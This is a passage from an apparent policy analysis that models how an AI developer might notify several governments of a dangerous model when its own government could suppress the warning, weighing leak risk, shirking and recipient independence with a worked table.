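
Under Sagan's version of shirking, three recipients are slightly worse than one. That seems too pessimistic for governments, since each has its own hospitals to protect and cannot rely on the UK to do it. But even in the columns that assume less shirking, there seems to be little to gain beyond four or five recipients.

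Sagan also argued that safeguards can tempt people into taking greater risks. He thought this helped explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Managers at the company that made its booster rockets had wanted to postpone the launch because of the cold, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that the vulnerable seal had a backup. The cold disabled both seals. A developer might likewise train a riskier model because it knew five governments would hear of any trouble. Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's ideas in *How a System Backfires* and found that overconfidence did not by itself make security backfire, but left the system more exposed to a failure that disabled everything. Shirking wasted effort and made such failures worse.

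People can also be braver in a larger group. Bunn points out that guards at some American nuclear plants expected to run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and might have fought in a larger force. A government that would not dare to challenge Washington alone might publish a warning if it knew that four others had received it too. In that case *r* would fall as the list grew, which is the opposite of the effect of shirking.

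Bunn wanted to settle such questions with data from mock attacks. Institutes could similarly agree to receive occasional practice warnings, with only their directors knowing which were real. After a few years they would know how often a recipient reads a notice, understands it and alerts the right agencies. This would give a rough value for *r*, but not for *c*, because no home government would press recipients to ignore a drill.

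### What leaks cost

If each recipient has a 5% chance of leaking what it receives, and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 5% with one recipient, 14% with three and 23% with five. The risk rises almost steadily, while each new recipient reduces the chance of suppression by half as much as the one before. At some point another recipient does more harm than good, and that point comes sooner the worse a leak would be compared with suppression.

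The table shows how harmful a leak can be before the next recipient stops being worth adding, with *c* at 0.2 and *r* at 0.5. A figure of 2.2 means that the recipient is worth adding as long as a leak would do less than 2.2 times the harm of suppression. The last column accounts for the possibility that most warnings go out under honest governments. It assumes that one home government in ten is captured, that *b* is 0.1 under a captured government, and that an honest government never blocks a warning.

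| Recipient | Home government certainly captured | One home government in ten captured |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8.0 | 0.73 |
| Second | 4.2 | 0.38 |
| Third | 2.2 | 0.20 |
| Fourth | 1.2 | 0.11 |
| Fifth | 0.6 | 0.06 |

If a leak of full test records were as harmful as suppression, a developer that was sure its government was captured should send them to four recipients, while one that put the chance of capture at only 10% should send them to none. This is a strong reason to put the details in escrow.

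A leaked one-page notice would do far less damage. If the leak did a tenth as much harm as suppression, even the doubtful developer should write to four governments. A leak might even do some good, since hospitals that read about it in a newspaper could prepare too. The last column also slightly understates the case for parallel notification, because it leaves out the help that foreign governments get from a prompt warning when the home government is honest.

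Leaving out details also makes a notice less convincing. If access to the records cut *r* from 0.5 to 0.3, three recipients with access would do as well as five with only the notice, and *P* would be about 0.30 when *b* is 0.1. Giving a few recipients supervised access to the records may therefore be better than notifying more recipients.

### Recipients that do not share a partner

The choice of recipients can matter more than their number. Suppose an American company warns Britain, Canada and Australia, which belong to the same intelligence alliance and depend heavily on Washington, so that *c* is 0.4. With *b* at 0.1 and *r* at 0.5, *P* is 0.53. Adding two similar governments lowers it only to 0.48. If the company instead chose three governments with less in common, and *c* fell to 0.1, *P* would be 0.29. Even if those three were less expert and each failed on its own 60% of the time,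 *P* would be 0.36, lower than for either of the first two groups.

Independent recipients are hard to find, since most governments with the skill to judge a warning rely on the United States for something. One approach is to notify governments that would fail for different reasons. Britain's AISI has the testers to assess a warning, but its ministers have much to lose by offending Washington. The EU's AI Office has fewer testers, but it has legal powers over developers, and 27 member states are harder to pressure than one cabinet. Singapore has less experience than Britain, but it is outside the Five Eyes and would not wait for those countries to agree on a response.

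China would be the most independent recipient for an American company, but it is also the rival most likely to exploit the news, so its chance of misusing a warning would be far above 5%. The best choice of recipients also depends on where the developer is based. A French company worried about its own government would gain little from notifying several EU governments that looked to France for advice, and more from notifying the UK and the US.
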